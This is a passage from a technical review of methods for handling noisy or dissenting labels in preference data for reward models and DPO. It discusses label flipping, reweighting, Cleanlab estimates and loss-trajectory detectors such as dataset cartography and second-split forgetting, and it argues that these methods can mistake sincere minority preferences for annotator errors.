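The choice of model used to select pairs may explain why both approaches can work. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the same dataset, so the pairs those models misranked were ones that broke the dataset's usual pattern. An outside model also misranks pairs where its learned preferences differ from the dataset's, and many of those pairs may be correctly labeled and informative. A fair test would use the same base model and the same number of pairs for both selection rules. Qi and colleagues include a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they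 describe it as choosing pairs with a large margin and low reward-model uncertainty, which is a different rule.

### Small-margin pairs and a different loss

Pang and colleagues first confirmed that small-margin pairs work poorly for DPO. They trained on three samples of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and performance fell steadily from the largest-margin sample to the smallest. They suspect that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when the two are nearly identical.

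Their method, MixDPO, applies DPO to the easier pairs, then supervised fine-tuning to the 7,387 pairs with margins below 0.5, about 12% of the dataset. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. With Llama 3 8B, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate was 14.4%, compared with 9.4% for ordinary DPO. On Arena-Hard, which also uses a language model as judge, MixDPO scored lower than ordinary DPO, 16.6% to 20.4%.

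This shows that the chosen responses are useful, but not that the labels are right, because fine-tuning hardly depends on the labels. If two answers about boiling an egg are equally sound, the model can learn from either one, and an annotator's mistake only changes which one it copies. Fine-tuning is also gentler on contested pairs because it never teaches the model that the rejected response is bad.

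The approach also works only within a narrow range of thresholds. Raising the threshold so that half of the dataset went to supervised fine-tuning lowered the length-controlled win rate to 3.8% and the raw win rate to 2.6%.

### Flipping labels that a model disagrees with

If difficult pairs are mostly mislabeled, reversing their labels should help more than dropping the pairs. Gao and colleagues flipped the labels on the hardest 40% of Argilla's pairs, saw no improvement, and concluded that label noise was not the main cause of the difficulty.

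Their test can only rule out a very high error rate. Flipping a group of labels reduces errors only if more than half of the group is wrong. Suppose 10% of a dataset's labels are wrong, all of them in the hardest 40%. Flipping that 40% corrects the 10% but corrupts another 30%, so the error rate triples. The researchers also ran this test on the cleaner of their two datasets. On UltraFeedback, they flipped only the labels that a strong reward model disagreed with, and win rates rose by about half a point.

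Flipping worked better in *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), which used two datasets of human choices, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless responses) and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The researchers trained a reward model on all the original labels, then flipped every label that contradicted the model's predictions, which was 25% of HH-RLHF and 20% of TL;DR. They used DPO to train one model on the original labels and another on the labels after flipping, and compared each with the same starting model.

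| Labels used for DPO | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the reward model disagreed | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The HH-RLHF gain is much larger than that, but the TL;DR gain could be due to chance.

Xu and colleagues concluded that flipping corrected more labels than it corrupted. But they instructed the judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to give the ranking most humans would give. The model's win rate under this judge would probably also have risen if every flipped label had been the sincere choice of someone with minority tastes, because flipping would have removed those tastes from the training data and made the model follow the majority more closely.

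Published agreement rates don't distinguish flipped labels from sincere dissent. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers could reflect a flip rate of about 25%, the share of HH-RLHF labels that Xu and colleagues flipped, but it could equally reflect 25% sincere dissent.

The flipped labels then served as the correct answers for the main experiments, which tested a way to save human effort. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model is trained on those labels. The method automatically flips the labels that conflict most strongly with the reward model's preferences, and people check the next group. Training then repeats with several copies of each human-checked pair and without the most doubtful AI labels. When people checked only 6% of HH-RLHF, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6%. Checking the same number of random pairs produced about one-sixteenth of that gain.

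This is error-based selection with a check before the extra weight. In a smaller experiment on HH-RLHF, the check and the weight were both necessary:

| Version | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No human checks | 75.0% | 75.7% |
| Human checks, without extra copies or removal of doubtful labels | 75.0% | 75.8% |
| Full method | 75.0% | 87.7% |

Four copies of each checked pair also worked better than one or eight.

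The simulated human checkers took their answers from the flipped dataset, however, so unlike real checkers, they never gave an answer that the original reward model had rejected. A second person will usually correct a mislabeled pair, but when people split 70 to 30 on a pair, a second person only adds another opinion, which the method would copy four times as if it were a correction.

### Automatic estimates of label noise

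*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates label noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags examples whose labels conflict with a classifier's predictions.

| Dataset | What the original labels record | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Ratings of how harmful a response is, among others | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | Ratings of single responses | 3.6% |
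| UltraFeedback | AI ratings of single responses | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | Choices between two responses | 39.0% |
| SHP | Choices between two responses | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues interpret the high rates as evidence of severe corruption. But the two datasets with high rates contain choices between responses, while those with low rates all contain ratings of single responses. Their table lists 321,600 samples for HH-RLHF, about twice its 161,000 training pairs, which suggests that they checked each response separately.

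If so, it would flag many correct labels. Suppose an annotator compares two sound answers about boiling an egg and picks the slightly better one. The other answer is labeled "rejected", but a classifier that sees only that answer would predict "chosen" and flag the label. If both answers were bad, one would still be labeled "chosen", and the classifier would flag that label too.

The results from Qi and colleagues are also evidence against taking the SHP figure literally. Their reward model ranked 69% of RewardBench pairs correctly after training on a random tenth of SHP, which would be surprising if nearly half of the labels had been reversed at random.

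One automatic method flags 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, and another flags 39%. Both figures measure how often a particular model's output conflicts with the labels, so they depend on the model as well as the data and don't estimate how many annotators made mistakes.

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose, matches each labeled response to the model's predictions for responses with similar embeddings and ignores the labels that fit worst. The share it ignores equals the Cleanlab estimate, so it would ignore 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF. The researchers did not test it on that dataset. They used the three datasets with low estimates and flipped some labels themselves. With 20% of labels flipped, the mean squared error on clean test labels fell from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF and from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback.

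Those results show that the method resists artificially flipped labels. On human choices, it could discard a minority's sincere labels because they conflict with the labels on similar responses, which is also why a neighbor vote could overrule them.

### Giving dissenting labels less weight

*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "minority-aware" form of DPO for image generators. The method reduces the influence of minority samples, although its name suggests that it protects them. The researchers count two kinds of label as minority samples: annotation errors, and what they call valid but niche preferences. They illustrate the second kind with two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Of the 25 people they asked, 18 preferred the left picture and 7 (28%) preferred the right one, which was also the dataset's winner. The method treats the dataset's label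 as one to suppress, even though those 7 people agreed with it.

The method, Adaptive-DPO, compares several saved copies of the model from different points in training. It calculates two quantities for each label:

- c is the average probability that the copies give to the opposite label.
- s is the variance of their reward gaps, which measures how much the copies differ from one another.

The weight on the pair is then

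weight = 1 / (1 + k × s × c)

where k is 10 for the smaller of their two image generators. Zhang and colleagues call these quantities "intra-annotator confidence" and "inter-annotator stability", but no annotator judges anything twice and the formula doesn't compare annotators. Both quantities describe the model.

The formula multiplies c and s, so a label loses much of its weight only when both are large. With c at 0.9, the weight falls to 0.18 if s is 0.5, but only to 0.92 if the copies nearly agree and s is 0.01. An obvious labeling mistake could therefore keep almost all of its influence if every copy rejects it with equal confidence, while a label on a matter of taste could lose most of its influence if the copies disagree about it.

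The researchers tested the method by flipping labels at random. They scored the generated images with ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. The smaller generator scored −0.15 before preference training.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

Adaptive-DPO did better with 30% of labels flipped than ordinary DPO did with none, which is good evidence that it resists random errors. The result doesn't show how it treats niche preferences, because random flips don't reflect anyone's taste, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority samples are distributed differently. The improvement on unaltered data doesn't distinguish errors from niche preferences either, since the scoring models they used would reward a generator for following common tastes more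 closely.

They also argue that text preferences depend on simple criteria such as length or accuracy, and that noisy text labels are therefore mostly errors. But in the coding of MultiPref and HelpSteer2, differences over length were the most common cause of disagreement, which suggests that noisy text labels are not mostly errors.

Another approach estimates a separate flip rate for every pair. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, assume that an annotator first forms a true preference and that something outside it, such as a distraction, may then reverse the label. If p is the probability that the true preference matches the recorded label and ε is the flip rate for that pair, the probability of seeing the label is

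(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

Their method, FA-DPO, minimizes the negative logarithm of this quantity. The table shows how strongly a single label affects the reward gap under this loss. A negative number means training pushes the gap toward the opposite label.

| Probability the model gives the label | Ordinary DPO | ε = 20% | ε = 50% | ε = 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0 | −0.16 |
| 18% | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0 | −0.09 |
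| 2% | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0 | −0.01 |

In ordinary DPO, the label that the model ranks most incorrectly has the most influence. With an estimated flip rate of 20%, that label has less influence than a correctly ranked one. This is nearly the opposite of error-based reweighting, and it is sensible if the estimated flip rates are right.

FA-DPO estimates those rates while it trains the language model, using each response's length, its predictability under the model, and its implicit reward, as well as the differences between the two responses on each measure. The reasoning is that annotators make more mistakes on long or confusing text. But people who prefer brief answers also disagree with the majority mainly when responses differ in length. The method can fit their labels either as sincere preferences or as flips, and the length features make it easy to fit them as flips, which would treat a shared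 taste for brevity as a predictable kind of mistake.

### Whether the evaluations could detect harm to a minority

A method that improves average results can still make a model worse for some people. Suppose a change raises satisfaction by 10 points for 70% of users and lowers it by 20 points for the other 30%. The average rises by 1 point, but scores from a judge that predicts the majority's choice would show the full 10-point gain and none of the loss.

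| Method | Source of the preference labels | How the researchers judged the result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping difficult pairs | AI ratings and a curated mixture | Language model judges and a reward model |
| Selecting the lowest reward gaps | Human choices and automatic ratings | RewardBench's answers and a language model judge |
| MixDPO | AI ratings | Language model judge |
| RLTHF's label flipping | Human choices | Language model told to predict the majority's ranking |
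| SelectiveRM | Human and AI ratings, with added flips | The original ratings and a safety judge |
| Adaptive-DPO | Human choices between images | Models trained to score images |

None of these evaluations reports results for separate groups of people, so none could have detected this kind of harm. UltraFeedback's labels come from an AI rater, so results on it can show whether a method copes with errors and subtle differences in quality, but not whether it is fair to dissenting human annotators.

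The selection and flipping experiments also used one final label per pair, so they could not check whether other people shared the labels that a model got wrong. None of them made this check for a reward model trained with error-based reweighting.

MultiPref has four annotators per pair, which would allow a direct test. A researcher could train a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair, collect the error set, and compare each misranked label with the three labels left out of training. If all three agree with it, the model probably made the mistake. If all three disagree, the label is probably a slip or an uncommon taste. If they split, the pair is contested. The researcher could then retrain with several values of λ and measure accuracy separately on held-out pairs with unanimous labels and on contested ones. As λ grows, accuracy on the unanimous pairs should rise if the extra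 weight mainly corrects the model's mistakes and fall if it mainly amplifies slips.

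## Separating errors from minority examples by loss trajectory

The test proposed above for MultiPref needs several labels per pair, which most preference datasets lack. A loss trajectory, the record of one example's loss during training, requires no extra labels. Researchers have used such records for years to find mislabeled images and sentences. If label errors and minority examples had different trajectories, a developer could use them to discard the errors and upweight the minority examples.

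### Shared patterns and memorized exceptions

Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they fit individual exceptions. *Learning Discriminative Dynamics with Label Corruption for Noisy Label Detection* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes this memorization effect, in which a network first learns simple, general patterns from correctly labeled data and then gradually overfits to the wrong labels.

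The argument for using loss trajectories extends this idea to rare examples. Suppose annotators usually prefer the longer response, but in 300 pairs they chose the shorter one because the longer one contains a dangerous instruction. A reward model gets these pairs wrong at first, but what it learns from one helps with the others, so their losses should fall together once it starts to recognize dangerous instructions.

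If an annotator mislabels a pair by clicking the wrong button, many similar pairs will still have the opposite label, so the model can fit the mislabeled pair only by memorizing something peculiar to it. Its loss should therefore stay high for longer than the loss on a minority example.

This reasoning assumes that errors are isolated. If a confusing instruction led annotators to make the same mistake on 300 similar pairs, the model could learn the mistake as a pattern, and the losses on those pairs would fall together as they do for the dangerous instructions.

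### Turning a trajectory into a number

Dataset cartography, which Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, summarizes a trajectory with two numbers. Let p_e be the probability that the model gives the recorded label after epoch e, and let E be the number of epochs. Confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and variability is their standard deviation:

confidence = (1/E) × Σ p_e

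variability = √[(1/E) × Σ (p_e − confidence)²]

When an example has low confidence and low variability, the model gives its label a low probability throughout training, so the label may be wrong. High variability means that the label's probability changed a lot during training.

The area under the margin, which Geoff Pleiss and colleagues also introduced in 2020, uses the model's scores before it converts them to probabilities:

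area under the margin = (1/E) × Σ (score of the recorded label − highest score of any other label)

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so the margin is r_chosen − r_rejected, which also appears in the Bradley-Terry loss. The area under the margin averages this difference over epochs, and confidence averages the probability computed from it. The main difference is that margins are unbounded, so epochs with large positive or negative margins count for more in the area under the margin.

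Second-split forgetting time requires a second round of training. The researcher divides the data at random into two halves, trains a model on the first half until it fits every label, and then continues training on the second half alone. Each example in the first half gets two numbers:

- Its learning time is the earliest epoch of the first stage from which the model always predicts the recorded label.
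- Its forgetting time is the earliest epoch of the second stage from which the model never predicts the recorded label again.

Three invented pairs about boiling an egg show how the measures work. In the easy pair, the long answer is better and the annotator chose it. In the rare pair, the long answer recommends reheating the egg in its shell in a microwave, so the annotator chose the short one. In the mislabeled pair, the long answer is better, but the annotator clicked on the short one by accident. The model gives the recorded labels these probabilities:

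| Pair | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Rare | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Mislabeled | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The measures summarize them as follows:

| Pair | Confidence | Variability | Area under the margin | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.6 | 1 |
| Rare | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.8 | 3 |
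| Mislabeled | 0.32 | 0.23 | −0.9 | 5 |

Confidence and the area under the margin rank the three pairs as intended. Variability separates the easy pair from the other two but barely distinguishes the rare pair from the mislabeled one.

Suppose the model then trains on the second half of the data. After one epoch, its probabilities for the three recorded labels are 0.98, 0.90 and 0.35, and after five they are 0.98, 0.70 and 0.10. The mislabeled pair has a forgetting time of 1, while the model still ranks the other two as their annotators did.

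The example also shows why it matters when Just Train Twice collects its error set. After the first or second epoch, the set would contain both the rare pair and the mislabeled one. After the third or fourth, it would contain only the mislabeled pair, so the method would give extra weight to the wrong label and none to the rare pair.

### Forgetting on a second split

*Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) is the clearest test of whether trajectories can distinguish different kinds of difficult example. The researchers created each kind on purpose and measured learning and forgetting times.

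To create mislabeled examples, they changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network learned many of the mislabeled images at the same time as correctly labeled ones, so learning time separated the two groups poorly. In the second stage, the network quickly forgot the mislabeled images and never forgot a large share of the correctly labeled ones.

To test complex examples, they mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with handwritten digits, which are much easier to classify, and added 10% label noise to both. The network learned many correctly labeled photographs as slowly as mislabeled ones. Forgetting time again separated these photographs from the mislabeled ones, because the network tended to retain difficult photographs once it had learned them.

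The experiment on rare examples used a dataset of 20 broad classes, each containing five subclasses with 500, 250, 125, 64 and 32 images. Learning time depended strongly on subclass size, with images from smaller subclasses taking longer to learn, but forgetting time hardly depended on it.

The researchers then tested how well each measure detects the labels they had changed. The table shows the AUROC of each measure, where guessing would again score 0.5.

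| Measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning time | 0.740 | 0.700 | 0.834 |
| Confidence over the first stage | 0.947 | 0.860 | 0.786 |
| Share of first-stage epochs with a correct prediction | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.912 |
| Forgetting time | 0.938 | 0.865 | 0.931 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.958 | 0.926 | 0.957 |

Confidence, which needs no second stage, detected errors slightly better than forgetting time on CIFAR-10. The two kinds of measure differ more in which correctly labeled examples they flag by mistake, and late learning flagged more of the useful ones than early forgetting did. When Maini and colleagues removed the images that the network learned last, accuracy on new images fell further than when they removed images at random. Removing the images that the network forgot first improved accuracy when the data contained label noise, and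 without added noise it did less harm than random removal.

They also fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They list ten of the sentences the model forgot earliest, and all ten have the wrong label. For example, "Lacks depth" is labeled positive. This suggests that the method can work on text with a pretrained model, but the list doesn't show how many correctly labeled sentences the model also forgot.

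The direct evidence on rare examples is narrow. Mislabeled and rare examples appeared together only in an artificial dataset of random numbers, where the network forgot the mislabeled points quickly and the rare ones slowly. With real images, the researchers studied them in separate experiments. Even the smallest subclass had about 16 images in each half of the data, and those in the second half could have kept the network from forgetting those in the first.

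Another practical weakness is that the method is sensitive to the learning rate in the second stage. If the rate is very low, a large network can learn the new data without forgetting anything, and if it is very high, the network may forget everything. In experiments, forgetting times were stable when the two stages used similar learning rates.

### Cue-conflicting examples can look like errors

In the same work, Maini and colleagues analyze a linear model with many more features than examples to explain why a network would forget errors before rare examples, and when it would not. A mislabeled example belongs to a common group, so the second half of the data contains many examples with the same features and the opposite label. Each training step on them moves the model's prediction for the mislabeled example away from the wrong label. A rare example, by assumption, shares no features with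 anything in the second half, so training there hardly affects it except through random drift. With unlimited training the model eventually forgets the rare example too, but for a period it has forgotten only the error.

Cue-conflicting examples do not satisfy that assumption. A duck in a forest shares its background with thousands of landbirds, and an answer about eggs with dangerous advice in its last paragraph shares its length with thousands of good answers. Further training on those common examples strengthens the shortcut and pushes the model away from the correct labels of the cue-conflicting examples, much as it pushes the model away from the incorrect label of a mislabeled example.

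The researchers trained a network to tell horses from airplanes, and the images it forgot earliest included airplanes on green backgrounds and horses on blue ones. As they point out, this is a useful way to discover that the network relies on the background. But a developer who discarded the earliest-forgotten images would also discard the ones that could correct that reliance.

First-stage measures have a similar problem, according to Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They analyze a simplified network that receives a shortcut feature of strength β_s and a genuine feature of strength β_c. If α is the share of examples on which the shortcut gives the right answer, the shortcut dominates early training when

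β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c

During that early period, examples that follow the shortcut all have an expected loss below log 2 (0.69), and those that conflict with it all have an expected loss above log 2, however clear the genuine feature is. On Waterbirds, where α is 0.95, this requires the background to be only about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. If the longer response were better in 60% of preference pairs, length would have to be 5 times as strong as the genuine signs of quality.

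Fazla and Hashemi conclude that the shortcut also dominates any score that rises with the loss, including cumulative loss and the area under the margin. To address this, they train two networks. The first gives extra weight to examples it already fits well, which tends to make it learn only the shortcut. The second learns to correct the first, so it has to rely on the genuine feature. Each example then has two average losses, one for the shortcut and one for the genuine feature.

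Their method uses these losses to pick a small training set. On Waterbirds, a network trained on the selected 10% of images reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced training on all images. However, the method starts by picking at random from the examples with a high shortcut loss, and a mislabeled duck on a pond also has a high shortcut loss. If 10% of Waterbirds labels were wrong and the first network followed the background exactly, about two-thirds of the selected images would be mislabeled, by the same arithmetic as in the earlier trimming example.

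A duck in a forest should have a high shortcut loss but a lower genuine-feature loss, since its label matches the bird. A mislabeled duck on a pond should have a high loss on both. Choosing examples with a high shortcut loss and a low genuine-feature loss might therefore separate cue-conflicting examples from errors, but the published selection rule does not use the genuine-feature loss when it picks from this group.

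Another recent method, from Kumar (2026) in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, blurs each training image after training has finished and checks whether the network's prediction changes. Kumar reasons that a network classifies majority images by a shared rule but memorizes minority images one by one, so its predictions for minority images are more fragile. On Waterbirds, blurring changed the prediction for about 70% of minority images and between 3% and 8% of majority images. Giving extra weight to images with fragile predictions raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, five points below the 85.8% achieved with the true groups.

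These figures come from a single run on one dataset without added label noise. If the explanation is right, networks memorize minority examples individually, just as they memorize errors, so the blur would probably flag both rather than separate them. Of the 462 images that Kumar flagged, only 169 belonged to a minority group. The other 293 did little harm because giving extra weight to a correctly labeled image is fairly safe. With noisy labels, many of those false alarms would be errors, and giving them extra weight would not be safe.

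The blur may also work for a simpler reason. It removes fine detail and leaves broad shapes and colors, so it could erase the bird while preserving the forest. The network would then rely on the background even if what it had learned about ducks was fully general. Testing this would require comparing the blur with a change that leaves the bird intact.

### Uncertainty over the course of training

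In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, on medical images. They found that entropy fell steadily for correctly labeled images and stayed high for mislabeled ones. This is a problem for entropy-based debiasing, which treats high entropy as a sign of a useful minority example. They also found that the entropy curve of a difficult but correctly labeled mole was almost identical to that of a mole mislabeled as melanoma.

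They separated the two by giving entropy a sign. At each epoch, entropy counts as positive if the network's prediction matches the recorded label and negative if it does not. The signed entropy integral is the sum over all epochs. For the three egg pairs, it is 1.41 for the easy pair, 0.01 for the rare pair and −1.44 for the mislabeled pair. The rare pair starts with two negative values, but later positive values cancel them.

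The formula can make a wrong label look less suspicious when the reward model gives it a lower probability, because a confident prediction has little entropy. A wrong label with a probability of 0.02 at all five epochs would have an integral of only −0.49, while one with a steady probability of 0.30 would score −3.05 and look much more suspicious. The area under the margin would rank these two in the opposite order.

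The researchers compared detectors by F1 score, which combines the share of flagged images that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled images that the detector flags.

| Dataset | Label errors | Entropy without the sign | Area under the margin | Signed entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 10%, added | 35.3% | 43.0% | 47.8% |
| Skin lesions | 30%, added | 50.5% | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Prostate tissue | 10%, added | 51.8% | 61.3% | 73.2% |
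| Chest X-rays | Natural | Not reported | 80.3% | 83.6% |

The sign clearly helps, but detectors with the lowest F1 scores still make many mistakes. If a detector with an F1 score of 47.8% flagged as many images as there were labeling errors, slightly more than half of the flagged images would have correct labels.

These scores also do not show whether the method spares minority examples, because they measure how well it separates mislabeled images from all correctly labeled ones, most of which are easy. A detector could score well on average while flagging every image of a rare disease as mislabeled. For the chest X-rays, the researchers compared labels taken from medical reports with the majority vote of five radiologists, so a label that matched a well-founded minority opinion would count as an error. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not designed for annotator disagreement.

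### Whether noisy losses are erratic

*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct claim about minorities. Its method, CreDRO, trains several networks and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. Each network learns only from the highest-loss examples in each batch, and the share it keeps varies from half the batch to all of it. The usual concern is that the networks will concentrate on label errors. The researchers answer that label errors produce "erratic and inconsistent" losses, whereas minority examples have consistently high losses, so training selects the minority examples more reliably.

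If this were generally true, a developer could find the minority by looking for steady high losses, but Wang and colleagues did not measure loss trajectories, and their dataset, CIFAR-10, has no labeled minority groups. They changed 10% or 20% of the labels and tested whether the networks' uncertainty could identify images from other datasets. With 20% noise, CreDRO scored 88.9% at recognizing photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, compared with 83.8% for a version that selected training examples at random. Selection by loss therefore remained useful for this purpose despite the noise, but the result doesn't show which examples the networks selected or why.

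CreDRO's mild selection could explain the result without any difference in steadiness. A network that keeps the half of each batch with the highest losses at most doubles the weight of any example. With 10% label noise, at most a fifth of the examples it learns from are mislabeled, even if it selects every error. Just Train Twice, which added 50 extra copies of each error, failed at the same noise level.

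Measured trajectories do not clearly support the claim either. In the medical images, the network's predictions persistently contradicted the labels of mislabeled examples, but sometimes matched those of difficult, correctly labeled ones. *Learning from Training Dynamics* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2022) did find more variance among mislabeled images, especially in the second half of training, but it compared different images at the same epoch. That variance could arise because the network memorizes some errors earlier than others, even if each image's own loss changes smoothly.

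### Errors that people confirmed

Most of these experiments created errors by changing labels at random. Real annotators make errors on examples that are hard for everybody, and those examples often have several reasonable answers. *VARIERR NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tested trajectory methods under these conditions.

The task is natural language inference, in which an annotator decides whether a short text implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labeled 500 items on which people were already known to disagree. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without knowing who had written it.

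A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it later rejected their own explanation. According to one text, a newspaper insert might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents, and the statement is that inserts can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered that the text doesn't settle the question, since it gives only the low end of the price, and stood by that answer. Another chose "contradicts" because 5 cents is not $5, but later rejected that explanation. "Contradicts" therefore counted as an error, although two other annotators found the explanation reasonable.

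Of the 878 distinct labels on the 500 items, 129 were errors by this definition. The researchers used each method to rank all 878 labels from most to least suspicious. They trained a small language model on the labels and recorded its trajectories for the cartography measures. They also tested Metadata Archaeology, which compares each trajectory with those of known errors. The table shows average precision, which is higher when errors are nearer the top of the ranking, and the number of errors among the first 100 labels.

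| Method | Average precision | Errors in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7% | 15 |
| Metadata Archaeology | 17.7% | 18 |
| Cartography, variability | 22.3% | 23 |
| Cartography, confidence | 22.8% | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.6% | 21 |
| GPT-4 | 31.3% | 46 |
| How many of 100 crowdworkers chose the label | 32.5% | 35 |
| How many of the four annotators chose the label | 40.8% | 42 |
| Approvals from the other three annotators | 46.5% | 47 |

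The trajectory methods did only slightly better than a random order at separating errors from legitimate disagreement, which is the distinction that matters for contested preference pairs. Roughly half of the 100 labels they ranked most suspicious were valid answers to items with more than one valid answer. A developer who discarded those 100 labels would have removed about twice as much legitimate disagreement as error.

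The trajectory methods might do better on an ordinary dataset. The researchers had chosen items that divide people, and a model has little chance to learn shared patterns from 500 items. The trajectory methods also lacked the written explanations that were given to GPT-4 and the three colleagues. The definition of an error is uncertain too, because annotators saw everyone's explanations before they judged their own. Some may have found a colleague's reading more persuasive even though their first answer was not a mistake.

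Trajectories did help when combined with counts from several annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how many of the four annotators had chosen them. When they broke ties by cartography's confidence, average precision rose from 40.8% to 50.4%, the best result in the study. In a dataset with one label per pair, every count is one, so the ranking depends on the trajectory alone.

Later work on the same dataset has focused on language models. In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), language models wrote explanations for every possible label and scored whether each explanation made sense. A label counted as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. Removing these errors from the training data improved a model's predictions more than removing the errors annotators had identified. Zuo and colleagues judged the predictions by how closely they matched the spread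 of answers from 100 crowdworkers. This is a better test for minorities than accuracy on majority labels, because a method that deleted every uncommon answer would match the spread poorly. A very strict threshold made the match worse, which suggests it removed valid labels.

Neither the original study nor this one shows that a language model could validate preferences equally well. An explanation such as "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper" is invalid because it rests on a misreading of the text. But "I like short answers" is a good explanation for choosing a short answer, and a language model can write it even when the annotator chose that answer by mistake.

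### One pass through the data

Trajectories also require several epochs, but developers often train reward models for only one. Command A's developers, who were building a language model for businesses, found that their reward models memorized so much that performance collapsed on a second epoch. They therefore made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality samples before training on about 350,000 high-quality ones.

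With one epoch, each pair contributes a single loss, usually from just before the model learns from it. Confidence is then one probability, and variability is always zero. In the egg example, the rare pair has a probability of 0.30 and the mislabeled pair has 0.25, a difference too small to act on. Second-split forgetting is unavailable because the model has not memorized the labels it would need to forget.

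A developer could pause training at, say, ten points during the epoch and compute the loss on every pair each time to get a trajectory. At each point, though, the model will have trained on some pairs and not on others. The losses on pairs it has not yet seen show how quickly it learns shared patterns, but not how hard those pairs are to memorize, the property that distinguishes an isolated error in the egg example.

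Another option is to train a separate model for several epochs and discard it afterward. It wouldn't matter if its performance on new pairs collapsed, because nobody would use it to train a language model. However, its trajectories would depend on its own abilities. In Gao and colleagues' data selection experiments, larger models benefited from pairs that were too hard for smaller ones, so a small diagnostic model's trajectories could make a subtle but correct label look like an error. No experiment described here has tested second-split forgetting on a reward model.

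### Why a slip and a conviction can have the same trajectory

The other obstacle would remain even with more epochs. Suppose an annotator chooses the short answer about boiling an egg because they like brief answers. In a second version of the dataset, the annotator meant to choose the long answer but clicked the wrong button. The prompt, responses and label are the same in both versions, so if the developer trains the same model on each with the same random seed, the loss will be identical at every epoch. No calculation based on the trajectory can recover a difference that is absent from the training data. The theorem about anonymous choices establishes the same limit for counts of labels.

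A loss trajectory can reflect how common a label is among similar pairs. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 pairs that are nearly the same to the model, each with a sound long answer and a sound short one. If 5% of the labels favor the short answer, the model's probability for those labels should settle near 0.05 before it starts to memorize them, and if 30% do, near 0.30. A developer could use this difference to tell isolated labels from kinds of pair on which annotators often disagree. But the 30% could come from people who like brevity or from careless annotators on a tedious task. Labels from a smaller minority look more like isolated mistakes, and those from a 5% minority would have the same trajectories as labels flipped by mistake at a 5% rate.

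Second-split forgetting would treat a minority's preferences as errors. The second half of the data would contain the same mixture of labels as the first, so training on it would return the model to the majority's ranking. The model would forget the dissenting labels from the first half, whether they were mistakes or real preferences. Removing the labels it forgets first would therefore remove the minority's preferences. Accuracy on a test set of majority labels would probably rise, and the developer would take this as evidence that the cleaning had worked.

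Detectors that learn from whole trajectories have the same difficulty. Jia and colleagues trained a neural network to recognize the trajectories of labels they had changed on purpose, and it also found errors in other image datasets. Kim and colleagues added deliberately mislabeled copies of images to the data and looked for other examples with similar trajectories. With ten or a hundred classes, a random wrong label is usually absurd, such as "truck" for a photograph of a frog. But a preference pair has only two possible labels, so reversing the label on a contested pair produces the one a sincere dissenter would have given. A detector trained on these reversed labels would learn to flag dissent.

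In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, a stable tendency of the annotator, and a situational slip caused by something like fatigue. They found evidence of all three in the VariErr data. To illustrate the last two, they describe an annotator who labels the same claims twice. The annotator wrongly rejects a true medical claim both times, but accepts a true claim about Venus the first time and rejects it the second. A model trained on one of those wrong labels could not learn whether the annotator would give it again, so the label's loss trajectory would not show whether the error was a stable tendency or a slip.

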